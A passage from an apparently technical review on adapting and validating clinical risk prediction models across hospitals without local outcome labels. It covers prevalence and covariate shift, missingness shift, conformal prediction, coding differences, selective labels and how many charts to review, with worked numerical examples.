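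The doubly robust estimator in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) also corrects for source outcomes being known only for tested patients. In simulations where the risk of patients with the same features differed between the populations, every estimator compared became more biased as the difference grew.

### How large a violation would change the decision

To measure how far the results depend on covariate shift, Steingrimsson and colleagues multiply every patient's odds of a yes-or-no outcome by the same factor:

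target odds = e^η × source odds for a patient with the same features

Covariate shift corresponds to η = 0. The analyst repeats the performance estimate for a range of η and checks where the conclusion changes. To keep the range realistic, the analyst can choose the lowest and highest plausible outcome rates and find the η that makes the average risk match each one, using the same calculation as intercept matching.

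Steingrimsson and colleagues illustrate the method with patients who had heart surgery in the Coronary Artery Surgery Study. The source patients had declined to join a randomised trial, and the target patients were in the trial. Among the source patients, 18.6% died within ten years. They considered target death rates from half to double that figure, corresponding to η from −0.95 to 1.25. Across this range, the estimated Brier score varied from 0.11 to 0.27.

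Much of that range comes from the death rate. If every patient's prediction equalled the true death rate, the Brier score would be 0.08 at the lowest rate and 0.23 at the highest. A hospital could learn more by asking when its treatment decisions would change. In the single-test example, with its 25% treatment threshold, a hospital that assumes covariate shift would treat only the patients who test positive. Halving everyone's odds would lower the positive patients' risk to 25%, and multiplying the odds by 6.3 would raise the other patients' risk to 25%. These limits correspond to outcome rates of 11.5% and 47%. If the hospital is confident that its outcome rate lies between them, this analysis supports treating only the patients who test positive.

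But the analysis considers only changes that multiply everyone's odds by the same factor. With the new assay, the odds fall for positive patients and stay the same for negative patients. The outcome rate is 12%, which is inside the limits, yet the true risk of positive patients is 22.5% and clinicians should not treat them. To cover such cases, an analyst would have to let the factor differ between groups, which widens the range of possible answers.

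### Estimating calibration error under prevalence shift

Neither the Brier score nor the AUROC measures calibration alone. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, estimate calibration error directly, assuming prevalence shift. They divide patients into groups with similar predictions and estimate the target's outcome rate in each group:

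estimated rate in a group = ω × (share of source patients who are in the group and have the outcome) / (share of target patients who are in the group)

Here ω is the target's overall outcome rate divided by the source's, which the researchers estimate from the unlabelled records. The calibration error is the average gap between these estimated rates and the model's predictions. (They usually square the gaps, average them and take the square root.)

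Suppose the outcome rate rises from 10% to 20%, so ω is 2. At the source, 5% of patients have a predicted risk of about 30%, and 30% of those have the outcome, which is 1.5% of all source patients. Doubling this gives 3% of target patients. If 6.1% of target patients fall in the group, the estimated outcome rate in the group is 3/6.1, or 49%, so the prediction of 30% is 19 points too low.

Popordanoska and colleagues tested the estimator on tissue images from Camelyon17. The source had five normal images for every tumour image, and they varied the target from that same ratio to four tumour images for every normal one. The estimates stayed close to the true calibration error even at the largest shift, but became more uncertain as the shift grew. They were least accurate with only 1,000 images from each population. They also got worse when tumours were very rare in the source data. In the most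 extreme case, the source had only 160 tumour images for training.

These differences also came from resampling, and the researchers note that real data do not typically meet the prevalence shift assumption. Sometimes the formula produces an impossible result, which is a sign of a problem. For example, if 3% of target patients fall in a group but the numerator is 4%, the estimated outcome rate is 133%.

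### Why a check can repeat the correction's mistake

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on estimating performance without labels has mostly relied on strong assumptions about the source of the shift, commonly that patients with the same features have the same risk at the old and new hospitals. If a hospital has already used that assumption to correct the model, an estimate based on the same assumption will make the correction look successful even if the assumption is wrong.

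The single-test example makes the problem concrete. A hospital that assumes covariate shift keeps the original risks of 40% and 5%, and one that assumes prevalence shift changes them to 83% and 28%. Each then estimates the ECE under its own assumption. The results, in percentage points, are:

| What really changed | Original risks: true ECE | Original risks: ECE estimated under covariate shift | Corrected risks: true ECE | Corrected risks: ECE estimated under prevalence shift |
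|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of patients | 0 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Outcome rate | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assay | 7 | 0 | 38 | 0 |

Both estimates are zero in every row, whatever the true error. More records would make them more precise, but they would still be zero. If each hospital used the other's assumption for its check, both estimates would be 31 points. That would show that the two assumptions disagree but not which is wrong, and both are wrong with the new assay.

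Confidence-based estimates have a similar weakness after some corrections. Unsupervised prediction alignment gives the target's scores the same distribution as the source's, so DoC and ATC return the source accuracy, whatever the true accuracy on the target is. Aligning the features perfectly has the same effect. Self-training can raise the estimate without improving the model, as in the pneumonia example, where it raised the average confidence to 100%.

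*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) includes a short program that shows this dependence. The user enters the source results for a yes-or-no marker and the target's outcome rate, then chooses one of three assumptions about what carries over, such as the predictive values or the sensitivity and specificity. The same data can give different risks under different assumptions.

### Checks that add information

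A check usually needs information from outside an assumption to show that the assumption is wrong. Measurements can provide that information without outcome labels. If the hospital in the single-test example ran 200 stored source samples on the new assay, about 40 of the 160 that tested negative on the old assay would test positive, which would directly reveal the measurement change. Records of scanner models, software updates, age and referral routes can also make one explanation more plausible than another.

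An outcome rate from a registry is useful for checking if the correction didn't use it. As the single-test example showed, it can rule out some explanations but can't confirm any.

Developers can also test the checks by hiding one source hospital's known outcomes and then comparing the estimates with them, as they do when tuning feature alignment. This uses real differences between hospitals instead of differences created by resampling.

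Even a few local labels provide information that unlabelled records cannot. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that detecting a change in the outcome rate takes fewer labels than detecting a change in the relationship between features and outcomes. It also recommends sampling from each important group of patients to estimate the rate more efficiently. In the single-test example, the hospital could determine the outcomes of 100 randomly chosen patients who tested positive. About 40 would have the outcome if only the mix of patients had changed, 83 if the outcome had become more common, and 22 or 23 if the assay was responsible.

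## Hospitals that treat, test or record patients differently

Two patients with identical records can have different risks because their hospitals treat them differently, for example by giving antibiotics sooner. Identical records can also come from patients in different conditions if one hospital tests everyone and the other tests only patients who look ill. These are clinical causes of conditional shift, which the usual label-free corrections assume does not occur. Data about a hospital's practices can sometimes make correction possible, even without data on its outcomes.

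### Treatment that changes the outcome

Suppose a model predicts death from sepsis using the information available on arrival. Among source patients with a certain set of features, half received antibiotics within an hour, and 12% of them died. The other half waited longer, and 28% died. The model has no information about the wait, so it gives all these patients the average risk of 20%. At a target hospital that treats 90% of such patients within an hour, their death rate would be

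0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 28% = 13.6%

The patients arrive in the same condition at both hospitals, so comparing their arrival records would reveal no difference.

If treatment times were available, developers could use source outcomes to estimate the risks with prompt and delayed treatment, then combine them in the target hospital's proportions, as in the sum above. This assumes that the two groups of source patients were otherwise alike. If doctors treated the sickest patients first, the less ill patients who waited would have had a risk below 12% with prompt treatment, and the estimate of 13.6% would be too high. If the target hospital uses a drug that no source patient received, the source data contain no information about its effect, and the developers would need trial results.

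Knowing the local death rate is not always enough to recalibrate a model correctly. In the single-test example, suppose the target hospital has the same patients and test as the source, but better treatment halves the risk of patients who test positive, from 40% to 20%. The outcome rate falls from 12% to 8%. Intercept matching would give positive patients a risk of 28% and negative patients 3%, but the true risks are 20% and 5%. The estimates are wrong because the treatment changed only the positive patients' odds, while intercept matching shifts everyone's.

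### Alerts that prevent the events they predict

A model can also change treatment through its own alerts. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 40% do have that risk under usual care. The model alerts staff to anyone above 25%, and the treatment they give halves the risk to 20%. In the hospital's data, the model now appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates the model to these outcomes, the same patients get a prediction of 20% and don't trigger an alert, so staff no longer treat them early and their risk returns to 40%.

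Outcome labels alone therefore don't solve this problem. Ulichney and Coston connect it to research on feedback loops, in which actions based on predictions change the data available for later training. The hospital can avoid the problem by first running the model without showing staff its predictions and collecting outcomes under usual care. Once staff start receiving alerts, the hospital needs a log of which patients triggered alerts and what staff did, as well as comparable patients who did not get the extra treatment. Randomly withholding some alerts would provide such patients, but it may be unethical if the treatment works.

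The same effect can come from the model's training data. If the source hospital collected that data after alerts began, the model may have learned the 20% risk of patients whom staff treated early. A target hospital that doesn't treat similar patients early would then see twice as many events as the model predicts, and its arrival records would not show why.

### What a blank result means

A test result in a patient's record provides a value, but it also shows that somebody ordered the test. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, distinguish two risks that a model might predict:

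- P(Y | recorded values), which uses only the values
- P(Y | recorded values, which values are missing), which also uses the pattern of blanks

One example is a model that predicts serious brain injury partly from whether the patient takes anticoagulants. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to say which medicines they take, so an injury is more likely when the medication history is blank.

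Suppose 10% of patients at both hospitals have a brain injury. At the source hospital, the medication history is blank for 60% of patients with an injury and 10% of the others, so it is blank for 15% of patients overall. Ignoring the effect of the medicines themselves, the risk of injury is 40% for patients with a blank history and 4.7% for the rest. The target hospital gets histories from a pharmacy database, which fails at random for 15% of patients. The share of blanks is the same, but the risk is 10% whether or not the history is blank. A model that relied on blanks at the source hospital would overestimate the risk for target patients with a blank history and underestimate it for the rest.

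A model that ignored whether a history was blank would predict 10% for everyone. This would be right on average at both hospitals, but it would discard useful information at the source hospital. If both hospitals recorded why a history was blank, the model could distinguish blanks caused by a patient's confusion from those caused by a database failure.

What a missing value indicates can depend on working practices within one hospital too. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (2022) gives the example of weight, which staff may measure before a planned admission but not in the emergency department. If such practices change, predictions that use an estimate of the missing weight may lose less accuracy than predictions that use the fact that it is missing.

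### When a blank looks like a "no"

The problem is harder if the record doesn't distinguish "no" from "unknown". Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, found that a US healthcare provider had recorded a COVID-19 vaccination for only 40.5% of 121,329 adults. According to public health data, 75.7% to 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many of the patients with no recorded vaccination had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy. A new question on the intake form could sharply raise the recorded rate even if the patients stayed the same.

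Zhou and colleagues call this missingness shift. The patients and their outcomes are alike at both hospitals, but different parts of the record are missing. If the record flags every missing value, and values go missing either at random or for reasons that depend only on fully recorded features, the problem reduces to covariate shift, and a model that uses the flags correctly needs no correction. The brain-injury example doesn't meet this condition, because whether a value is missing depends on the injury itself.

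Without flags, the risk attached to a "no" changes with the quality of the records. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 patients are vaccinated and have a 2% risk of severe illness, while the other 200 have a 10% risk. The source hospital records half of the vaccinations and the target hospital records 90%:

| | Recorded as vaccinated | Not recorded as vaccinated | Risk if not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
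| Source | 400 patients, 8 severely ill | 600 patients, 28 severely ill | 4.7% |
| Target | 720 patients, 14.4 severely ill | 280 patients, 21.6 severely ill | 7.7% |

The developers can work out the 7.7% without any target outcomes. The target hospital has 320 more recorded vaccinations per 1,000 patients. If better recording is the only difference, those 320 correspond to vaccinated patients in the source hospital's unrecorded group, where they account for 2% × 320 = 6.4 cases. Subtracting them leaves 21.6 cases among 280 patients, or 7.7%.

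But the same counts would arise if both hospitals recorded every vaccination and the target hospital's patients were vaccinated more often. The risk for unvaccinated patients would then still be 4.7%, and the correction would be a mistake. A vaccination registry could show which explanation is right.

For models with many features, Zhou and colleagues compare how often the two hospitals record each feature. If the target hospital records a feature less often, they delete source entries at random until the rates match, then retrain the model. If it records the feature more often, nobody can restore the missing entries for individual source patients, but Zhou and colleagues derive a correction from averages for linear models.

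The linear correction worked well in simulated data where two fields held the same measurement and each hospital mostly filled in a different one. An uncorrected model had a squared error 1.26 times the variance of the outcome, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. The correction reduced this to 0.19, close to the 0.18 of a model trained on labels from the target hospital.

When Zhou and colleagues moved mortality models between two eICU hospitals, the linear correction made predictions for real patients worse. It lowered the AUROC from 0.593 to 0.540 in one direction and from 0.576 to 0.556 in the other, and roughly tripled the squared error. Deleting entries also lowered the AUROC in both directions. The researchers point out that the hospitals probably differed in more than their records, and that a doctor may decide against a test because of the patient's condition.

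### Measurement patterns in intensive care

Staff usually measure patients more often when they are worried about them, so the timing and number of measurements can help predict death. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested whether this information transfers between hospitals. The models predicted, 48 hours into an intensive-care stay, whether the patient would die in hospital. Pike trained them on 7,762 patients at the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC databases, then tested them on later patients there and on 43,878 patients at 204 eICU hospitals:

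| Information used | AUROC, later Boston patients | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Latest values and trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Latest values, trends and measurement patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in the patients' values helped in both places, but measurement patterns clearly helped only in Boston. When Pike gave each eICU hospital equal weight, adding the patterns significantly worsened the log loss, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. The patterns improved predictions at only 48% of the hospitals.

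Measurement patterns did help models trained on eICU patients, both at eICU hospitals left out of training and at the Boston hospital, even when Pike cut the training sample to 7,762 patients. Pike suggests that variety in measurement practices may matter more than the number of patients, although the databases also differ in other ways. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) proposes a network that jointly predicts the outcome, the timing of measurements and which values are missing. It reports that models trained this way transfer better when these patterns change, for example between weekday and weekend admissions.

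Pike also deleted three-quarters of the measurements from eICU records at random. Models that used measurement patterns then did worse than models that did not use them, but retraining on records with similar deletions restored their advantage. The retraining used outcomes from other eICU hospitals, so developers could do the same for a target hospital that has no outcome labels. However, the retrained models did worse on complete records. Random deletion also imitates a hospital that measures less only imperfectly, because staff there may skip measurements mainly in patients who look well.

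### Prediction sets that leave out the deaths

Instead of a risk, a model can give a set of possible outcomes: death, survival, both or neither. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the true outcome for a chosen share of patients, called the coverage. For 90% coverage, the usual method is:

1. For each calibration patient, take 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the patient's actual outcome.
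2. Set the threshold so that about 90% of these scores fall at or below it.
3. For a new patient, calculate the same score for death and for survival, and include each outcome whose score does not exceed the threshold.

The guarantee holds if the new patients resemble the calibration patients. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on patients from other hospitals and care units, using 106,488 eICU records from 82 hospitals and 58,879 patients in six care units at the Boston hospital. The thresholds always came from hospitals or units other than those being tested, so the method needed no outcomes from the target hospital or unit.

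They first chose a measurement whose availability varied widely between hospitals or units (urine output or bicarbonate in eICU) and set separate thresholds for patients with and without it. Across the six combinations of database and model, coverage in the worse of the two groups moved closer to 90% by a median of 1.9 percentage points. But within individual eICU hospitals the gains were much smaller, and for gradient boosting the average error rose slightly. Separate thresholds can allow for different errors in patients with and without a test, but not for a change in those errors at a new hospital. Such a change can't be detected from the share of patients missing the test.

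Overall coverage also hid a serious problem with deaths. With gradient boosting and these thresholds, 89.5% of all eICU patients had sets containing their true outcome, but only 16.1% of those who died did. Because roughly one patient in ten died, the sets could leave out most deaths and still reach almost 90% coverage. You and colleagues then tried other ways of dividing the calibration patients:

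| Separate thresholds for | All patients covered | Deaths covered | Deaths covered in the lowest-risk third | Patients given both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each third of predicted risk | 90.0% | 51.2% | 0% | 8.2% |
| Each outcome | 89.7% | 90.3% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Each combination of risk and outcome | 90.0% | 90.8% | 91.6% | 63.7% |

Separate thresholds for each outcome covered 90.3% of deaths overall, but none of the deaths among patients the model had rated low-risk, whom staff are least likely to watch closely. In the Boston units, they covered 1.5% of such deaths. Setting a threshold for each combination of risk and outcome raised this to 89.2%. The estimates are rough, because each eICU test included only 23 to 60 low-risk deaths.

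The better coverage meant that nearly two-thirds of eICU patients, and 61.1% of those in the Boston units, received a set containing both death and survival. Such a set can't be wrong, but it gives staff no guidance. The combined thresholds also still depend on the model making similar errors at the calibration and target hospitals, and a difference in treatment could change those errors.

### The same diagnosis code with different meanings

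A model learns to predict what the source hospital records as the outcome. One hospital may enter a dementia code only after a specialist assessment, while another may enter it for a suspected case or to support a bill. Even the number of deaths in hospital depends on local practice, because a hospital that transfers dying patients to a hospice will record fewer deaths.

Chart reviews can make such differences repairable. Suppose specialists review a sample of records at each hospital and measure how often patients with and without dementia receive the code. Then

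chance of the code = sensitivity × true risk + false positive rate × (1 − true risk)

Suppose that at the source, 60% of people with dementia receive the code, as do 2% of people without it. If the model gives a patient a 20% chance of receiving the code, the patient's true risk of dementia is (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or 31%. At a target hospital where 90% of people with dementia and 1% of people without it receive the code, the same patient would have a 29% chance of receiving it. This calculation assumes that each hospital's coding error rates are the same for every kind of patient. The hospital must also decide whether it wants the risk of dementia, which clinicians usually need, or the chance of the code, which billing planners may need.

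Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Signal Fidelity Index-Aware Calibration for Dementia Predictions Across Heterogeneous Real-World Data*, try to correct predictions without chart reviews. Their Signal Fidelity Index scores the quality of each patient's diagnostic data from 0 to 1. It is the average of six components:

- how many of the diagnosis codes are specific
- how rarely the codes change between visits
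- how concentrated the codes are on a few diagnoses
- how many diagnoses come from a suitable setting, such as neurology
- how often a visit with a dementia code also has a dementia drug recorded
- whether the most common inpatient and outpatient diagnoses agree

The correction raises a patient's risk if the index is above the training average and lowers it if the index is below:

new risk = model risk × [1 + α × (patient's index − training average) / training average]

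With the recommended α of 2 and a training average of 0.5, the formula raises a predicted risk of 20% to 28% for a patient with an index of 0.6 and lowers it to 12% for a patient with an index of 0.4. It can also produce impossible risks, such as 112% for a patient with an original risk of 80% and an index of 0.6.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on 2,500 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients, with a model that used only age and race. They report that the AUROC rose from 0.687 to 0.799 and the share of dementia cases found rose from 31% to 41%. The precision after correction is less clear, because it is 0.62 in one table and 0.91 in another. None of the results tables includes calibration error.

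The gains don't show that the index corrects for coding differences. In the simulation, 90% of patients with dementia received a dementia drug, compared with 3% of the others, and the diagnosis also influenced which codes patients received. The index therefore gave the model strong evidence of who had dementia, which probably explains why the corrected AUROC was higher than the model's 0.715 on its original population. Cheng and colleagues also used the simulated outcomes to choose α, which a hospital without labels could not do.

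The correction could make calibration worse at a real hospital. If staff there use vague codes and the average index is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the formula lowers the typical prediction by 40%, even when dementia is as common there as at the source. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing on real records.

### Outcomes known only for tested patients

Source labels can be unrepresentative too. If the outcome is a raised troponin, the source hospital knows it only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. Ulichney and Coston estimate a model's average error at a target hospital while allowing for both this selection and a different mix of patients. Their method rests on four assumptions:

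- Among source patients with the same recorded features, those with and without a test have the same risk.
- Covariate shift holds between the two hospitals.
- Every kind of source patient has some chance of getting the test.
- The source data include enough patients of every kind seen at the target.

Under these assumptions,

target error = average over source patients of w(X) × (D / π(X)) × error

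Here w(X) is the usual importance weight. D is 1 for patients with a test and 0 for the others, who add nothing to the sum. π(X) is the chance that a source patient with features X gets the test. If doctors test only 20% of patients with certain features, each tested patient with those features counts five times, to represent themselves and four similar patients without a test.

Suppose half of 1,000 source patients are over 70, compared with 70% of target patients. The model's average error is 0.30 for patients over 70 and 0.10 for the others, so its error at the target is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.24. But doctors at the source test only 20% of patients over 70 and 80% of the others:

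| Correction | Weight if over 70 | Weight if 70 or under | Estimated target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Patient mix only | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Testing only | 5 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| Both | 7 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The estimates are weighted averages over the 500 patients with a test. The full correction gives large weights to the 100 who are over 70, so the effective sample size is about 195. Ulichney and Coston use a doubly robust version of this correction to make the estimate more stable.

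One experiment used real patient characteristics from four eICU hospitals but simulated the outcomes and the testing, so the true error was known. About 30% of source patients had a label, and older patients, who had higher risks, were less likely to have one as the selection grew stronger. The combined method had the least bias at all three hospitals whose patients differed from the source. But its total error, which also includes random variation, was about the same as that of correcting only for patient mix at one hospital and correcting only for testing at another.

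They then used real laboratory results to define four outcomes, including a raised troponin and a low blood oxygen level. For B-type natriuretic peptide, a marker of heart strain, the combined method gave a much larger error estimate at two of the target hospitals than the uncorrected source data did. Nobody can say which estimate was closer, because the outcomes of untested patients are unknown.

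Hospitals can't confirm the first two assumptions from their records. A doctor may order troponin because a patient looks grey and sweaty, which the recorded features don't capture. Suppose half the patients with the same recorded features get the test, and their risk is 30% while the others' is 10%. The weighted estimate for the whole group would be 30%, but its average risk is 20%. In simulations with a hidden influence of this kind, every estimator became more biased as the influence grew. Recording the reason for each test would help, and so would testing a random sample of the patients doctors wouldn't normally test.

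The method estimates a model's error but does not change its predictions. If the assumptions hold, developers could use the same combined weights to recalibrate the model.

### When the records contain what changed

A repair without target outcomes is possible only if the records contain the thing that differs between the hospitals. Let A stand for it, for example the time to treatment or the reason for a test. The risk at the target hospital (T) is then

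P_T(Y = 1 | X) = Σₐ P(Y = 1 | X, A = a) × P_T(A = a | X)

The source data give the risk for each value of A, and the target's unlabelled records show how common each value is there. This calculation gave 13.6% in the sepsis example. It requires patients with the same X and A to have the same risk at both hospitals. If the target hospital does not record A, its records are consistent with many different risks, as the impossibility results would suggest.

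A must vary in the source data as well as be recorded. A hospital that gives every patient the same treatment, or applies one coding rule throughout, has no data on outcomes under an alternative. Combining source data from several hospitals with different practices can provide this variation, which may be why measurement patterns transferred better from eICU to Boston than from Boston to eICU.

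## Deciding whether to recalibrate, collect labels or withhold the model

A hospital without outcome labels can use a model unchanged, correct it without labels, review some patients' charts to obtain labels, or withhold it. The choice matters most for patients whose predicted risk is near a treatment threshold, because a wrong correction can move their predicted risk across it.

### How a wrong correction harms a patient

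Suppose clinicians treat patients whose risk is 10% or more. The outcome rate is 5% at the source hospital and 10% at the target hospital. If the source hospital's model gives a patient an 8% risk, the prior-odds correction multiplies the patient's odds by 2.11 and raises the risk to 15.5%, so clinicians treat the patient.

This correction is right under prevalence shift. But if the rate is higher only because the hospital sees more high-risk patients, this patient's risk is still 8% and the treatment is needless. Every other patient with an original risk between 5% and 10% would also be treated needlessly. If the rate instead falls from 10% to 5% only because fewer patients are seriously ill, the correction cuts a true risk of 15% to 7.7%, and a patient who should be treated is not.

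Net benefit puts both kinds of mistake on one scale. For n patients and a treatment threshold t,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, each false positive counts as one-ninth of a true positive.

Suppose the model gives only three risks, 2%, 8% and 30%, and all are correct at the source. These are the net benefits per 1,000 target patients:

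| Why the rate rose from 5% to 10% | Original risks | Corrected risks |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of patients (400 at 2%, 400 at 8%, 200 at 30%) | 44.4 | 35.6 |
| Prevalence shift | 31.6 | 45.5 |

In the first row, the original model selects the 200 patients at 30%, of whom 60 have the outcome, so the net benefit is 60 − 140/9 = 44.4. The correction adds the 400 patients at 8%. Only 32 of them have the outcome, and the harm from the 368 needless treatments outweighs the benefit of treating those 32. Under prevalence shift, the correction adds 227 patients, 35 of whom have the outcome, and the benefit of treating those 35 outweighs the harm from the 192 needless treatments.

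A hospital could detect the mistake in the first row by comparing the average corrected risk (17.4%) with the known rate (10%), but only if it has local scores.

### When the local rate is uncertain

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, propose judging a model over a range of possible outcome rates. Clinicians or earlier surveys supply a lower and an upper limit. At each rate in between, the method applies the prior-odds correction and calculates the net benefit, then averages the results. It spaces the rates evenly in log-odds, so that half the range between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 lies below about 1 in 1,000. (Their version of net benefit rewards true negatives instead of penalising false positives, which doesn't change comparisons at a given rate.)

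In the example above, suppose prevalence shift holds and the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 10%. The average net benefit per 1,000 patients is 25.8 if the hospital always adjusts to the true rate, 21.5 if it keeps the original risks, and 25.0 if it treats everyone with an original risk of 8% or 30%. Not knowing the exact rate therefore lowers the average net benefit by only 0.8 here. Mistaking a change in the mix of patients for prevalence shift lowers net benefit by 8.9 at a rate of 10%, and averaging over rates can't reveal that mistake because the calculation is based on prevalence shift.

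Flores and colleagues also give the example of APACHE IV, a severity score for intensive care. In the public part of the eICU database, it had a higher AUROC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, even though it was badly miscalibrated for the African American patients and hardly at all for the Caucasian patients. They warn that the sample was too small to generalise from.

### Looking for the cause before recalibrating

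Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to adjusting a miscalibrated model before anyone has asked why it is wrong. In their example, Hospital A builds a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it. The real cause is that the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumours differently, and which version is better depends on facts that the calibration statistics don't contain:

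- If Hospital A's approach is typical and B's is unusual, the original model is better for most other hospitals.
- If B's approach is typical, the recalibrated model is better for most.
- If both are common, each hospital should choose the version that matches its own pathology.
- If a third approach is also common, developers need a third version.
- If B is about to adopt A's approach, the original model is preferable even at B.

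In the first case, the recalibrated model still suits Hospital B, and the harm comes from passing it on to other hospitals. The last case is more troubling for a single hospital, because a correction that fits last year's outcomes will be wrong after the change.

An explanation can also help hospitals that have no labels. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a prostate cancer model developed with data from a screening trial, where staff had to record every patient's family history. In ordinary clinics, staff may record it only when it is remarkable, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative, so a recorded family history is associated with a higher risk there. Any clinic can check how its staff record family history without waiting for biopsies. The researchers add that about 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so a separate validation study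 at each is impractical.

The case for recalibrating anyway is that patients keep getting inaccurate risk estimates while the search goes on. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues advise considering recalibration whenever evidence suggests it could meaningfully improve a model's usefulness. In their view, a miscalibrated model may harm patients even if it does better than treating everyone or no one, when recalibrating it would substantially raise its net benefit.

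A hospital with outcome labels can measure how wrong the predicted risks are now, whatever the reason, so it can recalibrate at once while it investigates the cause. Without labels, it has to look for the cause first, because each label-free correction is right only for certain causes.

However, local outcomes can be a poor target for recalibration. *Fixing the Leaky Pipe* (2023), a paper on cancer models, recommends planning for recalibration but warns that calibrating to local outcomes can embed inequalities in care. If one group of patients dies more often because it gets worse treatment, recalibration will build those extra deaths into the group's expected risk.

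### How many labels are enough

A few hundred chart reviews can correct a large error in the overall level of risk. If patients' risks are similar, the intercept is about as uncertain as a raw local rate from the same number of patients. For 300 charts and an outcome rate of 12%, the 95% interval is about 0.35 log-odds either way, so a patient given 12% could have a risk anywhere from 9% to 16%:

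| Charts reviewed | Expected outcomes | Range for a 12% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 7% to 20% |
| 300 | 36 | 9% to 16% |
| 500 | 60 | 9% to 15% |
| 1,000 | 120 | 10% to 14% |

The intervals are somewhat wider when patients' predicted risks vary. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each chart, 300 charts take 50 hours.

The number of charts a hospital needs depends on the treatment threshold. For a patient at 12% risk, 100 charts are enough to show that the risk is below a 25% threshold, but it takes about 1,000 to show that it is above a 10% threshold. These figures cover only the intercept. Estimating the slope takes more patients, and Van Calster and colleagues stress that a full calibration curve needs a large sample. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024), adjusting both intercept and slope generally worked better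 than adjusting the intercept alone.

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, show that a hospital should use its first labels to correct an existing model rather than build its own. Using 50,106 stays at 46 eICU hospitals, they trained a mortality model on half the hospitals and tested it on the rest, where the ratio of observed to predicted deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43. Rescaling each hospital's features by its own means and standard deviations, which requires no labels, made no noticeable difference.

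The researchers added labelled patients in steps of 200 at the largest test hospital. The recalibrated model's AUROC stayed at 0.849, while that of a model trained only on the local patients started at 0.614 and reached 0.796 with 2,400 labelled patients. The study doesn't give a minimum number of labels for good calibration.

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested recalibration with local samples of 100 and 500 patients, using logistic regression and three pretrained networks that predict risks from tables of patient data. The study measured the average gap between each predicted risk and a smoothed estimate of the actual risk. In records from a stroke trial, where the rate of death or dependency was 80% in one population and 55% in the other, re-estimating the intercept and slope on 500 local patients cut the gap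 from 0.20–0.22 to 0.014–0.023. In sepsis data, where the outcome rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, the gap fell from 0.12–0.14 to 0.025–0.033. A sample of 100 helped less in both datasets.

Recalibrating on small samples did harm when there was little to correct. In simulations with no shift, recalibrating models developed on 500 patients with data from another 100 made calibration worse. In one case the calibration gap rose from 0.015 to 0.035. Even recalibrating on 500 patients made most models slightly worse if they had been trained on 3,000 patients from the same population. Isotonic regression gave the worst results with either sample size. A hospital with only 100 labels is therefore better off using them to check for a large error than automatically refitting the model.

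Labels can make a model's uncertainty estimates more accurate without making the model more useful. Chutani and Yalavarthy (2026), in *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, trained a network on retinal scans from several manufacturers and tested it at an Iranian eye hospital. They used conformal prediction to give each scan a set of possible diagnoses, with a target coverage of 95%. Thresholds from the source data gave 84.6% coverage. Resetting the thresholds with labels from 10% of the hospital's patients raised coverage to 94.9%, but the share of scans with a single diagnosis fell from 65% to 31%. Recalibration did not change the network, so it could reach the target only by adding diagnoses to the sets.

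### Choosing which charts to review

The simplest sound way to choose patients for labeling is to take a random sample of all those for whom the hospital would use the model, or to include every such patient over a fixed period. Using only charts that staff already have reason to review, such as those of patients who died or triggered an alert, distorts the estimated outcome rate. The period must be recent enough to reflect current care but long enough ago for any outcomes to have occurred.

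Sampling some groups more heavily can make better use of reviewers' time. Suppose the model would flag 1,000 of 10,000 patients. A random sample of 300 would contain only about 30 flagged patients, too few to show how many alerts are right. The hospital could instead review 150 flagged and 150 unflagged patients. If 45 and 6 of them have the outcome, the estimated rate for the hospital is

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 4% = 6.6%

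and not the raw 51/300, or 17%. Compared with a random sample of 300, this design cuts the standard error of the positive predictive value from 8.4 to 3.7 percentage points and hardly changes that of the overall rate (1.5 points instead of 1.4). The same weights belong in the recalibration.

Chart reviewers should not see the model's prediction, because it could sway their judgement. Two of them should read some of the same charts to show how often they disagree. Chart review can't supply outcomes that nobody recorded, so selective labels remain a problem unless the hospital also tests or follows up a random sample of untested patients.

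### Silent running

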